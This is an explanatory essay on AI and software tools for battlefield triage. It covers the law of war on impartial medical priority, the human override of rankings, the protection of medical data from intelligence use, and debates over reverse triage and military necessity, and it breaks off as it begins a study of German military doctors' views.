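# Algorithmic battlefield triage: impartial care, human oversight and liability for errors

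## What is algorithmic battlefield triage, and what is in use?

Triage is the sorting of casualties into an order of treatment or evacuation when there are too few staff, beds or vehicles to care for everyone at once. Historians usually trace the military practice to Dominique Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's armies who insisted on treating the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. In algorithmic triage, software does part of this work by estimating a casualty's risk or recommending a category, an order or a treatment. Most such software only informs or advises a person, who then acts, but a few experimental devices give fluids or oxygen on their own.

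Interest in these tools has grown because armies expect to hold their wounded for longer before evacuation. Western forces got used to the "golden hour", the aim of getting a badly wounded soldier to surgeons within sixty minutes, which depended on helicopters that could fly more or less freely. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026), presented at a US military medical conference, describes how drones now watch and strike evacuation routes and jamming disrupts the radios used to call for a vehicle. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues expect a war between comparable powers to bring casualty rates unseen since the Second World War. Medics would then face complex triage decisions repeatedly while the same patients remained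 in their care.

### From the point of injury to the surgeon

Wounded soldiers often treat themselves first, usually with a tourniquet from their own kit, and a comrade helps if they cannot manage it. A medic then controls any bleeding that can be stopped from outside the body, opens the airway, checks the breathing and requests evacuation, stating how urgent it is.

From there the casualty moves through levels of care that NATO armies number as roles. *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams* (Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes the American version. Role 1 covers treatment at the point of injury and the battalion aid station. Role 2 is a forward surgical team, the first level that can perform surgery. Role 3 is a combat support hospital with specialists and intensive care, and Role 4 is a hospital in the home country. The first steps take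 minutes and the last ones take days, with crews giving care on the way.

Different people make the decisions at different points along this route. The medic sorts the wounded at the point of injury, but whoever controls the vehicles and aircraft decides whether to send one. At the surgical team, a triage officer, normally an experienced clinician, sorts the arrivals again, and the surgeon decides whom to operate on. Each may reverse the previous decision, since a casualty who was stable an hour ago may not be now.

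All of them use roughly the same four categories. Immediate casualties will die soon without a procedure that could save them, such as draining the air from around a collapsed lung. Delayed casualties need surgery or a hospital but can wait some hours without much added danger. Minimal casualties can walk and can often dress their own wounds. Expectant casualties have injuries so severe that they would probably die even with all the care available, or would use up care that could save several others. They receive pain relief, and somebody should reassess them later.

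Whether a casualty is classed as expectant depends heavily on circumstances. A soldier with burns over most of the body might be immediate in a quiet hospital but expectant at an aid station where thirty others are waiting. Assigning a triage category therefore requires information about the situation as well as the casualty, including how much blood is left for transfusion and when the next vehicle will come. Software that reads only pulse and blood pressure lacks this information about the situation.

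### What the software does

Software in this chain can estimate one risk, recommend a category, rank several casualties against each other, or treat a casualty. These four uses differ in how much of the decision the medic gives up.

The most mature work estimates a single risk, usually bleeding. The median survival time from haemorrhage is only two to three hours, according to *Vital Signs* (Lagasse, 2024), an article in the US Army's acquisition magazine about an Android app called APPRAISE-HRI. The app receives heart rate and blood pressure over Bluetooth from a monitor on the patient. Its first module discards unreliable readings, such as the false jumps in heart rate that a shaking helicopter produces. The second applies a regression formula, fitted to the records of earlier trauma patients, to the heart rate and the pulse pressure (the gap between the upper and lower blood pressure readings).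 A bleeding patient's heart tends to speed up while this gap narrows, because each beat pushes out less blood. The formula gives the likelihood of haemorrhage as a number from 0 to 1, and the third module converts this into one of three levels. Level II is the average risk in the test population, level I is half that and level III is double.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared APPRAISE-HRI in April 2024, after a test on data from about 6,000 trauma patients. *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* (Lagasse, 2024) reports that the Army then looked for companies to license it. The Defense Health Agency's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025) mentions training programmes for medics, with broader adoption still to come, but names no unit that carries the app. On that evidence, it would be premature to describe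 APPRAISE-HRI as fielded.

Heart rate and blood pressure can look normal until a patient has lost a dangerous amount of blood. Victor Convertino and colleagues at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research have tried to address this with compensatory reserve measurement, a continuous index of the body's remaining capacity to compensate for blood loss. The Uniformed Services University's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Hemorrhagic Shock for Injured Warfighters* (2026) presents it as a way to detect the crisis before an ordinary monitor would.

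Field AI Triage, a research project involving MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Boston Medical Center, uses software to estimate whether a casualty will need a blood transfusion, a chest drain or an operation to open the abdomen. The software works from vital signs, sex, visible wounds and the cause of injury, with or without an ultrasound examination. Lagazzi and colleagues ran it on the records of 391 people from 37 mass-casualty events, whom a special operations surgical team had treated in 2017 and 2019. Of these, 76 had received blood and 39 had had their abdomen opened. The researchers conclude that the software can predict such needs from data immediately available in the field. They also note that surgeons in these teams often open the abdomen to find out what is wrong, so a recorded operation does not prove that the patient needed one, and a model trained on the records also learns the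 surgeons' habits. The team plans an app that would use the medic's spoken report and vital signs from wearable sensors, but has not yet tested the system on live patients.

The US Marine Corps is buying a different kind of tool, a portable "smart" ultrasound scanner. Seck (2026), in *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield*, reported on 27 October that the Corps was speeding up its acquisition of the scanner and a blood refrigerator. Eleven days earlier, the headline of Myers (2026), *Marines fielding new tech for prolonged medical care on the battlefield*, used the word "fielding" for a package that included ultrasound, so the scanner seems to be somewhere between purchase and general issue. Ultrasound can reveal blood in the abdomen or air around a lung, and AI in portable scanners generally helps a user without specialist training to aim the probe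 or read the image. The scanner helps the medic find injuries, but the medic still does the triage.

The second function is recommending, and Ukraine is the clearest case of its use in war. According to an article from the American College of Surgeons, Ukraine's military medical system relies on separate AI modules inside its devices, including one for triage. No central system gathers all the patient data and makes recommendations from it.

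Chatbots also make recommendations, but they mostly suggest treatment steps rather than a triage category. Business Insider reported in September 2026 on two first-aid apps, ALICE in Ukraine and FieldCare GPT at the University of Pittsburgh. FieldCare GPT runs on a high-performance laptop with no internet connection, which matters where a radio signal can draw fire. It answers questions from a library of 29 military medical texts. In a pilot, Tran, one of its inventors, asked it 14 questions about injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds, and six expert referees judged the answers. On average, they found 95.2 per cent acceptable. If every referee judged every answer, that is 80 favourable judgements out of 84. The complaints were about the wording of two answers and the order of the material.

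This evidence is encouraging but very thin. Fourteen questions cannot cover combat medicine, and an expert's approval of an answer does not show that a patient would survive. Answers took 48 seconds on average, which is too long for a severed artery but tolerable during prolonged care. Tran's group has since begun a larger study with 200 prompts and has run the software alongside police first-aid courses in California, where responders treated simulated casualties. FieldCare GPT is therefore still on trial, in training exercises. Hassan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar assistant in *Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings*, which they built on a low-code platform that requires little programming. There is almost no evidence from real wards in war zones for any of these tools. Prigg, Robinson and colleagues (2026) want clinicians in conflict zones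 to have chatbots, but they concede in *AI is already in the theatre of war* that whether such AI can support clinicians' decisions safely "remains largely unexplored".

Ranking casualties against each other is still a research subject. The American defence research agency DARPA studies it in its In the Moment programme, and its British counterpart Dstl ran a trial with DARPA on how people and AI work together in triage scenarios with no correct answer. British researchers are also working on ATRACT, a drone to help medics assess casualties from the air. In *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, expects the next major advance to include mass-casualty triage from sensor data and AI guidance that helps even non-clinical responders decide who needs care next.

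In practice, software may help medics rank patients even if it isn't labelled as a ranking tool. A medic with APPRAISE-HRI readings for four patients has something close to a ranked list. Lagasse notes that the FDA cleared the app for "situational awareness" and not to direct treatment. But its lead developer, Jaques Reifman, told the Defense Health Agency that it lets medics focus on those at the greatest risk of dying and evacuate them first.

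Software that treats patients is the furthest from battlefield use. A closed-loop system measures the patient and adjusts the treatment by itself, within set limits. Pittsburgh researchers have tested one, TRACIR (Trauma Care in a Rucksack), on bleeding animals, including during ground and air transport. Its successor, CRUISE, is being developed with US defence funding and is only semi-autonomous, so that a person stays involved in decisions, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*. Automatic oxygen control has reached human trials. The August 2026 programme of the Military Health System Research Symposium (MHSRS) lists a randomised clinical trial of it in acutely ill adults, and a talk on a field device that resuscitates patients in shock from blood loss.

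### Four casualties and one surgical place

Prigg and colleagues describe a hard triage decision from one author's experience in northwest Syria, with some details changed. A small hospital in Idlib had no surgeon on site. A woman in obstructed labour needed a caesarean, a man was bleeding heavily into his abdomen, and a child needed a leg amputated after an airstrike. The nearest general surgeon was two hours away and might not get through. Both intensive care beds were occupied, one by a young woman who had almost no chance of survival. Then another bombing sent in more wounded.

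Nobody in that hospital had survival percentages. The running example includes them, but both the example and its numbers are invented. Four casualties reach a surgical team that has room for only one.

| Casualty | Survival if treated now | Survival if delayed | Gain from immediate care | Medical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own soldier, light wound, fit for duty in three days | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4 |
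| B: enemy soldier, abdominal bleeding | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C: local child of six, chest wound | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2 |
| D: own soldier, chest wound | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 |

The gain is the first probability minus the second, which is how much the surgical place raises that person's chance of survival. If all four had to wait, the expected number of survivors would be 0.97 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 2.27. Giving the place to B raises it to 2.77, while giving it to A raises it only to 2.29. Ranking by gain gives the medical order B, C, D, A. Ranking by the chance of survival with treatment would give A, D, B, C instead, so the designers' choice of which number to rank by greatly affects who is treated first.

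Under the four triage categories, A is minimal, but B, C and D would probably all count as immediate, so only a ranking can separate them. Small changes in the estimates can also alter parts of the ranking. If the child's chance of surviving a delay were 0.46 instead of 0.40, the gain for C would fall to 0.29 and D would move ahead of C.

A commander who is short of soldiers has a reason to want A back in three days, and many people on A's side would put D before B without thinking of it as a choice. The problem of impartiality is whether software can keep such preferences out of its ranking, including those that enter through its data. The problem of oversight concerns the medic, who may look at B, disagree with the software's ranking and have a minute to act. It covers how the medic can overrule the software and whether an exhausted person will do so when it matters. The problem of liability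 is who must answer for a wrong ranking if the child dies waiting, whether the medic, the commander, the state or the company that made the software.

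## What does the law of war require when the wounded are sorted?

Soldiers have had a legal claim to care from their enemies since 1864, when a group of states adopted the first Geneva Convention. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two Additional Protocols of 1977 extended that claim. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and Sick Persons*, it has also counted since 2005 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. The customary rules come from a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation whose tasks include interpreting these treaties.

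| Rule | Whom it binds | Whom it protects | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Geneva Convention, Article 12 | All states, in wars between states | Wounded and sick members of armed forces, and some people who accompany them | Only urgent medical reasons justify priority |
| Common Article 3 of the four Conventions | All parties to other armed conflicts, including armed groups | Everyone who is out of the fighting | No adverse distinction, but no rule on order |
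| Protocol I, Article 10 | States party, in wars between states | All wounded, military or civilian | No distinction except on medical grounds |
| Protocol I, Articles 15 and 16 | The same states | Civilian medical staff (15) and anyone doing medical work (16) | Nobody may force them to act against medical ethics |
| Protocol II, Articles 7 and 9 | States party, and armed groups that control territory there | All wounded, and medical staff | As Article 10; nobody may require staff to give non-medical priority |
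| Customary Rule 110 | All parties, in any armed conflict | All wounded | No distinction except on medical grounds |

Every state has ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Under Article 2 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), the First Convention applies to declared war and to any other armed conflict between its parties. The most relevant sentence for triage is in Article 12: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". This rule covers an army's own wounded and the wounded enemy soldiers in its hands, so rank gives a colonel no priority over a private from the same battalion.

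Common Article 3, which covers conflicts "not of an international character", is much less detailed. Its text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016), obliges the parties to collect the wounded and care for them but does not specify the order. The ICRC revised its interpretation of the article in 2025. The main changes discussed in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (Fortin, 2026) concern coalitions, support for warring parties, and gender and marginalised groups.

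More than five-sixths of states have joined the Protocols, according to the ICRC's *《日内瓦第一公约》评注* (2022), the Chinese edition of its 2016 English Commentary on the First Convention. The United States signed both Protocols but has ratified neither. Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either.

This gap matters most for civilians. Of the four casualties in the running example, Article 12 covers the three soldiers but not C, the six-year-old. The Fourth Convention gives wounded civilians "particular protection and respect" but has no equivalent of Article 12's sentence on priority. Protocol I extends that rule to civilians, because its definition of the wounded includes anyone who needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts. The ICRC's glossary adds newborn babies and expectant mothers. For an American surgical team, however, the child's equal place in the queue rests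 mainly on Rule 110. In 2006, American officials disputed the customary-law study's method but did not single out that rule.

Among the articles on medical staff, Article 15 bars an occupying power from making civilian medics give anyone priority except on medical grounds. An occupier that forced a local hospital to use software that favoured the occupier's troops would break that rule. Article 16 applies to everyone who does medical work. Nobody may punish them for care that accords with medical ethics, whoever receives it, or compel them to act against those ethics. They may also refuse to give the enemy information that they think would harm a patient, and may refuse their own side unless its law requires disclosure.

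### What counts as a medical reason?

The treaties leave the term undefined. The ICRC interprets it using medical ethics and accepted professional standards. States and courts may read the article differently from the ICRC's Commentary, but about sixty specialists from around the world, including senior military lawyers, reviewed the draft.

On the ICRC's reading, staff may treat the severely wounded before the lightly wounded, keep scarce painkillers for those with the worst injuries, and direct time and supplies to where they will save the most people. Some patients will then get no treatment, have it stopped partway, or get no place in a vehicle. The ICRC accepts this because it takes "urgent medical reasons" to include the needs of all the casualties as a group. Staff may therefore consider both expected benefit and scarcity, provided their reasoning is medical.

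The most urgent patient is usually also the one who would benefit most from treatment. Ranking the four casualties by their chance of surviving a delay, lowest first, gives B, C, D, A, which is also their order by gain. A fifth casualty, E, is a soldier with a head wound who will die within the hour whatever anyone does. E ranks first by urgency but last by benefit, behind even A with the light wound, because giving E the surgical place would not raise the expected number of survivors.

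The ICRC's reading of Article 12 is more convincing than a literal one, which might still give E priority because the word "urgent" is in the text and "benefit" isn't. An operation that cannot help E is hardly care that E's condition requires, and the drafters of the Protocols referred simply to medical grounds.

E still has a claim to care. The ICRC holds that even a fatal wound calls for some pain relief, and killing a casualty out of mercy is unlawful. E may therefore be last in line for surgery but first for morphine. Software that gives each casualty a single priority score for all care cannot represent this, so its designers need to specify which scarce resource the ranking is for.

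Few real cases are as clear as E. The expectant category also includes people whom "complicated and prolonged treatment" might still save, according to the US Army definition given in a report from the Simons Center (2026), which works on military ethics and cooperation between American agencies. Once a second surgeon arrives, there may no longer be a medical reason for an expectant label that nobody has reviewed.

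Who goes first can also depend on whether a program counts lives or years of life. If C could expect another 70 years of life and B another 45, the surgical place would add 0.35 × 70 = 24.5 expected years for C and 0.50 × 45 = 22.5 for B. A program that maximised years of life would put the child first. The ICRC writes of helping as many people as possible, which favours B, but it does not discuss formulas of this kind. Age clearly matters where it affects survival, but it is unsettled whether the years a patient has left are a medical ground.

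Military usefulness is not a medical reason for treating someone first. An aid station may treat the lightly wounded quickly so that they can return to the fighting, but the ICRC rejects doing so at the expense of the seriously wounded. A can have a dressing from anyone who is free, but not the surgical place. The Simons Center describes recent arguments that, in a large war, the soldiers who can return to duty soonest should be treated first. The ICRC reads Article 12 as prohibiting this whenever it makes a more seriously wounded person wait. In *Caring for Compatriots*, Michael Gross argues that necessity may sometimes override medical need, which would be an exception to this rule.

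### How much care is "practicable"?

Under both Protocols and Rule 110, the wounded must receive care "to the fullest extent practicable", a standard that allows for limited means. According to the ICRC, a rich army owes more than a poor one, and a hospital behind the lines owes more than a medic at the front. Keeping a patient barely alive is not enough if the staff can do better. There is no required ratio of medics to casualties, but a state that sends its army to war with no medical service breaches its duty.

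The law also requires a minimum standard of medical care. A claims commission that judged how Eritrea and Ethiopia had treated prisoners in their war of 1998 to 2000 did not expect either country to match the medicine of developed states, but it did not accept poverty as an excuse for falling below a basic minimum. Deliberately withholding available care is worse, and may amount to the crime of wilful killing if the patient dies.

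The standard must also be the same for both sides. If an army's own soldiers wear sensors that feed its triage software, the software will have no readings for an enemy casualty who arrives without one. The qualifier "practicable" would excuse a medic who has no spare monitor, but probably not an army that expected to take prisoners and planned to monitor only its own soldiers.

Better treatment for some patients is not automatically adverse distinction against others. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces flew their own wounded to Germany or the United States once they were stable, while wounded Iraqi prisoners stayed in Iraq. The ICRC considers this a hard case, but sees a good argument that the practice was lawful if the Iraqis received the same standard of care as Americans treated in Iraq. On this argument, the rule exists to secure proper care for the enemy and does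 not bar an army from giving its own soldiers the best care. The argument fails once the extra care draws staff or supplies away from enemy patients. When there is only one surgical place, favouring D deprives B or C of it.

Equal care sometimes requires treating patients differently. The ICRC gives the example of women's needs during and after pregnancy, and it accepts extra measures for patients whose social position keeps them from getting help. By the same logic, a medic may spend longer examining a prisoner who cannot describe his pain in the medic's language. *How Should Access to Military Health Care Facilities Be Controlled in Conflict?* (Bricknell, Whetham and colleagues, 2022) examines the separate question of who gets into a military hospital.

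### When a triage system also serves intelligence

Impartiality concerns the choice between patients, while neutrality, in the Red Cross sense, means not taking sides in the war. An army medic belongs to a side, wears its uniform and may carry a light weapon to defend patients, but the law requires the medic to give impartial care and take no part in the fighting. A triage system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. It might correctly rank B first but pass the position of B's comrades to the artillery, or it might keep all its data inside the aid station but favour its own side's wounded.

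Medical units lose their protection if they are used to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside their humanitarian function. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the enemy must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the unit ignores it. A unit does not commit a harmful act by having light weapons for self-defence, armed guards, arms taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, or soldiers there as patients, but none of these exceptions concerns data.

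The ICRC's *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025) explains that protection extends to units that collect, transport, diagnose or treat the wounded. Sensors that serve only triage therefore have a good claim to it. However, a triage drone might film a hillside with both casualties and an enemy trench in view. Sending the casualties' positions to whoever controls the ambulances is humanitarian work, but sending the trench's coordinates to the gunners is a military use that could end the drone's protection, just as putting an artillery observer on a hospital roof could end the hospital's.

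Other uses are harder to classify. A commander can use casualty counts to judge which companies can still fight, but armies have always reported their losses without making the aid station a target. An intelligence cell that searches the drone's stored video for enemy positions is much more like the observer on the roof. The system would probably lose its protection even if the medics knew nothing about the search, because the test is how someone uses it.

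Protocol I is stricter about aircraft. Article 28 bars medical aircraft from collecting or transmitting intelligence and from carrying equipment meant for it. They may not search for the wounded over contested or enemy-held ground without the enemy's prior agreement. A drone that only looks for casualties might not qualify as a medical aircraft, because the definition depends on transporting patients, medical staff or supplies. ATRACT, the British research drone, would raise this question. A drone that served both medics and intelligence officers from its first flight would never have been exclusively medical, so it would have no special protection and the enemy would not have to give a warning before attacking it.

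Medical staff can lose their protection too. Lawyers disagree about whether this takes a harmful act or the narrower "direct participation" in hostilities, but a medic who knowingly relays targets has done both. The wounded keep their protection even if the system beside them becomes a lawful target. The ICRC wants attackers to count nearby wounded soldiers when they weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The US Defense Department took the opposite view in its 2015 manual, and *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* criticises both positions.

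### Must a human do the ranking?

None of these rules specifies who must rank the casualties. Article 12 places its duties on the party to the conflict, and it regulates the order of treatment and the reasons for it. The ICRC also accepts that soldiers without medical qualifications may have to give the care when nobody better qualified is available, so the article can hardly reserve triage for doctors. On this reading, an army may let software rank the wounded if medical reasons support the ranking.

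The reasons for a ranking matter even when the result looks right. Software that put D ahead of A because D was an officer would produce the correct medical order in this case, but the wrong one if the officer had the lighter wound. An army cannot show that a ranking rests on medical reasons unless it can tell which inputs determine it. The ICRC describes the duty of care as one of due diligence, and it is difficult to see how an army could meet that duty without testing which inputs affect the software's rankings.

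The strongest evidence against this reading comes from the rules on medical staff. Article 16 of Protocol I and Article 9 of Protocol II protect medics from orders to act unethically or to favour someone on non-medical grounds. They also protect patients, because medics are free to refuse such orders. Software cannot refuse an order, so if it did all the sorting, these articles would protect nobody. The ICRC also relies on professional ethics to define a medical reason, so if the profession required a clinician to make the final decision, that rule could become part of the legal test.

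These articles protect the medics who are present by limiting what an army may compel them to do, but they do not require it to have a medic present for every decision. An army may make the software's ranking the default, but it may not order a medic to follow the ranking once the medic has seen that B's sensor has slipped and that B is bleeding to death. Article 16 forbids such an order in states that have joined Protocol I, and the ICRC's customary Rule 26 extends the ban to other states.

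## May military necessity come before medical need?

Article 12 allows an army to rank its wounded only for urgent medical reasons. Some officers and ethicists nevertheless think that an army close to defeat should first treat the soldiers who can fight again, and some defend a medic who puts a comrade before a stranger. Anyone who accepts these arguments will want triage software to apply the same priorities.

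### The same ethics in war and peace

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, holds that the ethical principles of health care are the same in armed conflict as in peacetime. Michael Gross quotes this position in the journal Ethik und Militär. Psychiatrists and paediatricians see very different patients, but both must avoid harm, protect privacy and treat people impartially, and on this view the same duties apply to doctors who treat soldiers.

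The position also has practical merit. Each army's wounded may end up in the other's hands, and neither army has much reason to keep a rule that the other side suspends when losing. The rule is also workable in war. According to *Triage and Equality* (1992), a historical study, battlefield medicine has widely and successfully used egalitarian triage, while utilitarian triage, which aims at the greatest total good, has appeared only sporadically.

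The position allows for scarcity, which a city hospital may also face after a train crash. The dispute is about whether winning the war can be a reason to choose one patient over another.

### Gross on necessity and comradeship

Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, thinks military necessity may sometimes come before medical need. He argues in Ethik und Militär that medicine serves individual patients, whereas an army serves a political community that may ask some of its members to die for its liberty or territory. If a unit is about to collapse for lack of soldiers, treating the lightly wounded first so that they can return to fight may prevent a defeat worse than the deaths of some patients who could have lived. Gross adds that only a side with a just cause can claim necessity, so an oppressive regime could not use the argument.

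That condition helps little in an aid station. Almost every army believes its cause is just, so both sides would end up reversing the order of treatment. The argument also depends on a link between returning soldiers to duty and the outcome of a battle. That link is plausible for fifty soldiers on a collapsing front, but very weak for one soldier with a light wound on an ordinary day.

Gross's other argument is about comradeship. He describes a case from Iraq in which an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier both had gunshot wounds to the chest and low oxygen levels. There was one chest tube tray and enough local anaesthetic for one patient. The other patient would have a needle put into his chest to release the trapped air, and a flight medic would monitor him. Participants in an American workshop unanimously chose to give the chest tube to the American, "because he's our brother".

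Military usefulness cannot explain that answer, since the two men were allies and saving either presumably had the same military value. Gross's reasons are that loyalty within a platoon keeps up morale and that people have special duties to those close to them, as parents do to their children. He draws on the "ethics of care", a school of moral philosophy that considers particular relationships as well as impartial rules. The extent of the duty to comrades depends on how unequal the injuries are.

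When the injuries are equal, as in the Iraqi case, Gross allows comradeship to break the tie, but only after every impartial criterion has failed to separate the patients. He accepts that a coin toss would be impartial, but argues that it would ignore a real duty. This is his most persuasive case, although nationality is still not a medical reason. But a medic with little equipment often can't tell whether two wounds are equally severe. In the running example, the child C and the soldier D are close enough for a small error to reverse their order. A medic who treated such close cases as ties could put the soldier first every time, turning a tiebreaker meant for rare cases into a regular preference.

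Gross thinks medics should treat an enemy first when his injuries are far worse than a comrade's. Medics sometimes say that they would treat a comrade's slightest wound before any enemy, but he thinks they mean that they would stabilise the comrade and then turn to the dying enemy soldier. His reason for putting the enemy first is the "rule of rescue", the duty to help a stranger in great danger when the burden is reasonable. Comradeship therefore can't justify treating A, who has a light wound, before B, who is bleeding into the abdomen, and only the argument from necessity could.

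The hardest cases are those in between, where supplies could save one compatriot or two enemies, or where a compatriot may lose a limb and an enemy his life. Gross thinks a medic may sometimes choose the compatriot in these cases, just as a parent may save their own child rather than several strangers. But a parent who works as a triage nurse may not move their own child up the hospital's queue. The nurse is distributing the hospital's care, and a medic is likewise distributing the army's, under rules the army has accepted. The analogy therefore doesn't give the medic authority to favour the compatriot, though it explains why the choice is painful.

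Gross argues that enemies and strangers are still owed a minimum of care, which may mean stabilising or sedating an enemy soldier while a comrade goes first. He also argues that medical staff should not abandon an enemy they have begun to treat when their own wounded arrive, because treatment creates a new relationship with its own obligations. This concession weakens the argument from comradeship, because a medic can then owe as much to a patient as to a fellow soldier.

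In a later work, *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, Gross (2024) writes that staff should not abandon the seriously injured unless it is "absolutely necessary to save the day". Departing from medical need would require clear evidence of a much greater non-medical benefit.

### Reverse triage in a large war

Advocates of reverse triage believe that a large war could meet that standard. Wissemann, a US Army nursing officer who served in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, makes this case in *Large-Scale Combat Operations Will Bring New Medical Ethics Challenges* (2023). A multinational exercise in 2023 predicted 8,500 casualties in 18 days among 30,000 troops. A 240-bed Army hospital needs 46 large transport aircraft to reach the theatre, and the wounded would not get care within the golden hour. The wars since then support part of this forecast. *From MASCAL to Campaign Medicine*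 (Dilday, 2026) draws on Ukraine and Gaza to argue that field hospitals should train for a sustained flow of casualties and slow evacuation, as well as for sudden surges.

Wissemann argues that in such a war, most of the urgent casualties would die before they reached a surgeon. Medics who spent their supplies on them might have nothing left for patients they could save, and the army would run short of soldiers for the next battle. In *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, Butler describes the strategic version of the argument, that the fastest victory heals the most people. Butler also thinks that reverse triage is easier to justify in a just war, and that asking medics to practise it in an unjust one puts them in a very difficult position.

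Wissemann's article combines two proposals that need separate answers. The first is to treat delayed casualties before immediate ones to save more lives. He puts immediate casualties at 10 per cent of the wounded and delayed ones at 30 per cent, so in theory medics could save three times as many people. Saving more lives is a medical reason, and ranking by gain already takes it into account, as it does for E, the soldier with the fatal head wound. But medics would save three times as many only if the delayed casualties would otherwise die, and by definition most of them can wait for some time.

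The other proposal is to favour those who can return to the front. Wissemann notes that in 37 per cent of more than 10,000 cases recorded in a US military trauma registry between 2007 and 2020, the patient returned to duty within 72 hours without leaving the theatre. Many wounded soldiers therefore recover quickly, though many of these patients probably needed little more than a dressing and some rest. The figure does not show how many more would have returned, or how much sooner, if medics had treated such patients ahead of the seriously wounded.

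The proposal is also easier to defend among an army's own wounded than between wounded from opposing sides. D has joined the same army as A and shares an interest in the line holding, since D may be captured or killed if it breaks. Soldiers in that army could in principle agree before a battle that the lightly wounded would be treated first in an emergency, without knowing who would be hurt. B could never agree to this, because B would be risking death to help defeat B's own army. C, the child, has no part in the fight. Article 12 protects D as well as B, so the law forbids putting A ahead of either, but the moral objection is much stronger for B and C.

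Reverse triage could defeat its purpose even among an army's own soldiers. *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, Beam's chapter in a US Army textbook, reserves it for "extreme conditions", when a battle is going so badly that the line units may not have enough soldiers left to win. Beam accepts that the utilitarian argument is then strong, because a collapse would cause more casualties. But troops take risks partly because they expect good care, and they might be less willing to fight if they learned that severe wounds put them last. The wounded might also see each other as competitors. A lightly wounded soldier might not want to be treated before a dying friend, especially if it meant returning to the front sooner.

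An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reaches a similar conclusion but uses "reverse triage" to mean limiting the care of those least likely to survive, for instance by capping the blood or ventilator days one patient may have. The aim is to save more lives, so military usefulness need not be a factor. The essay still warns that withholding treatment from a conscious patient for the sake of casualties who have not yet arrived would damage trust and morale, perhaps enough to outweigh the benefit.

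### What armies have done

Despite this debate, very few examples of reverse triage are documented. A search of databases, doctrine and printed works found 29 English-language records, of which 18 discussed reverse triage in the military. They contained only three possible instances: the German army's practice in the Second World War, the use of penicillin in the same war, and a reported case in the Falklands War of 1982. The English-language literature may well omit some cases, but three possible instances are weak evidence that reverse triage is a normal part of war.

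Current US doctrine does not include reverse triage either, although it does include returning soldiers to duty. Beam compares two editions of the Army's manual for planning medical support. The 1985 edition, written with a Soviet attack in mind, made the return-to-duty rate the focus of the medical service. The 1994 edition ranked six rules for planners, with saving lives third and returning soldiers to duty last. More recently, in *Combat-Ready Care*, the U.S. Army Medical Command wrote that triage must help to "clear the battlefield, preserve life, and maximize return to duty".

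These are aims for a whole medical service, and an army can pursue them by placing aid stations close to the front or giving the lightly wounded their own treatment area. The aims do not require a medic to leave B bleeding while A gets the surgical place. Gross therefore overstates the rules of mass-casualty triage in writing that they require staff to return compatriots to battle before treating the more critically wounded.

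Gross and Beam both rely on a story about penicillin. In their version, army doctors gave the scarce drug to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could soon fight again, and withheld it from men with battle wounds, who could not. Gross dates this to 1942, and Beam presents it as an example from American history.

*Gonorrhoea a question of tactics* (Howie, 1979) gives a rather different, first-hand account. James Howie was deputy director of army pathology at the British War Office in May 1943, when troops in North Africa were preparing to invade Sicily. Some of the soldiers due to lead the assault had gonorrhoea that resisted the usual drugs. Howard Florey, who helped develop penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns opposed giving it to these soldiers. They argued that doctors already knew it cured gonorrhoea but still had to learn how best to use it on burns, head wounds and gas gangrene. They also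 warned that Parliament would ask why "scallywags" were getting the drug while wounded men went without.

The question went to Downing Street, and the file came back with a marginal note that the department understood to be Winston Churchill's. It said that the drug must not be wasted and must be used "to the best military advantage". Leo Poole, the general in charge of pathology, took this as a reason to treat the gonorrhoea.

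Howie wrote from memory 36 years later, and nobody had traced the file. When he told Florey about the note in 1966, Florey found it entirely credible. If the account is right, military usefulness decided where a scarce drug went, but the main competing use was research on wounds, and the decision came from an office in London. Howie does not describe a doctor passing over a dying soldier to treat one with gonorrhoea.

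Other sources also suggest that some of the wounded received penicillin. In its May 1943 health report, the US Army Service Forces (ASF, 1943) listed infected fractures and burns, as well as chronic gonorrhoea, among the conditions on which doctors had tested the drug. According to HistoryNet, early shipments went to field trials on wounded soldiers in North Africa and Italy. The penicillin story is better evidence about how governments allocate supplies than about how medics sort casualties.

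### What military doctors say

Evidence on what today's military doctors think is also limited. For *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian doctors in Germany. They recruited them through hospital departments, including those of all five German military hospitals. They asked 13 prepared questions based on four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm and justice, and sorted the answers into themes.

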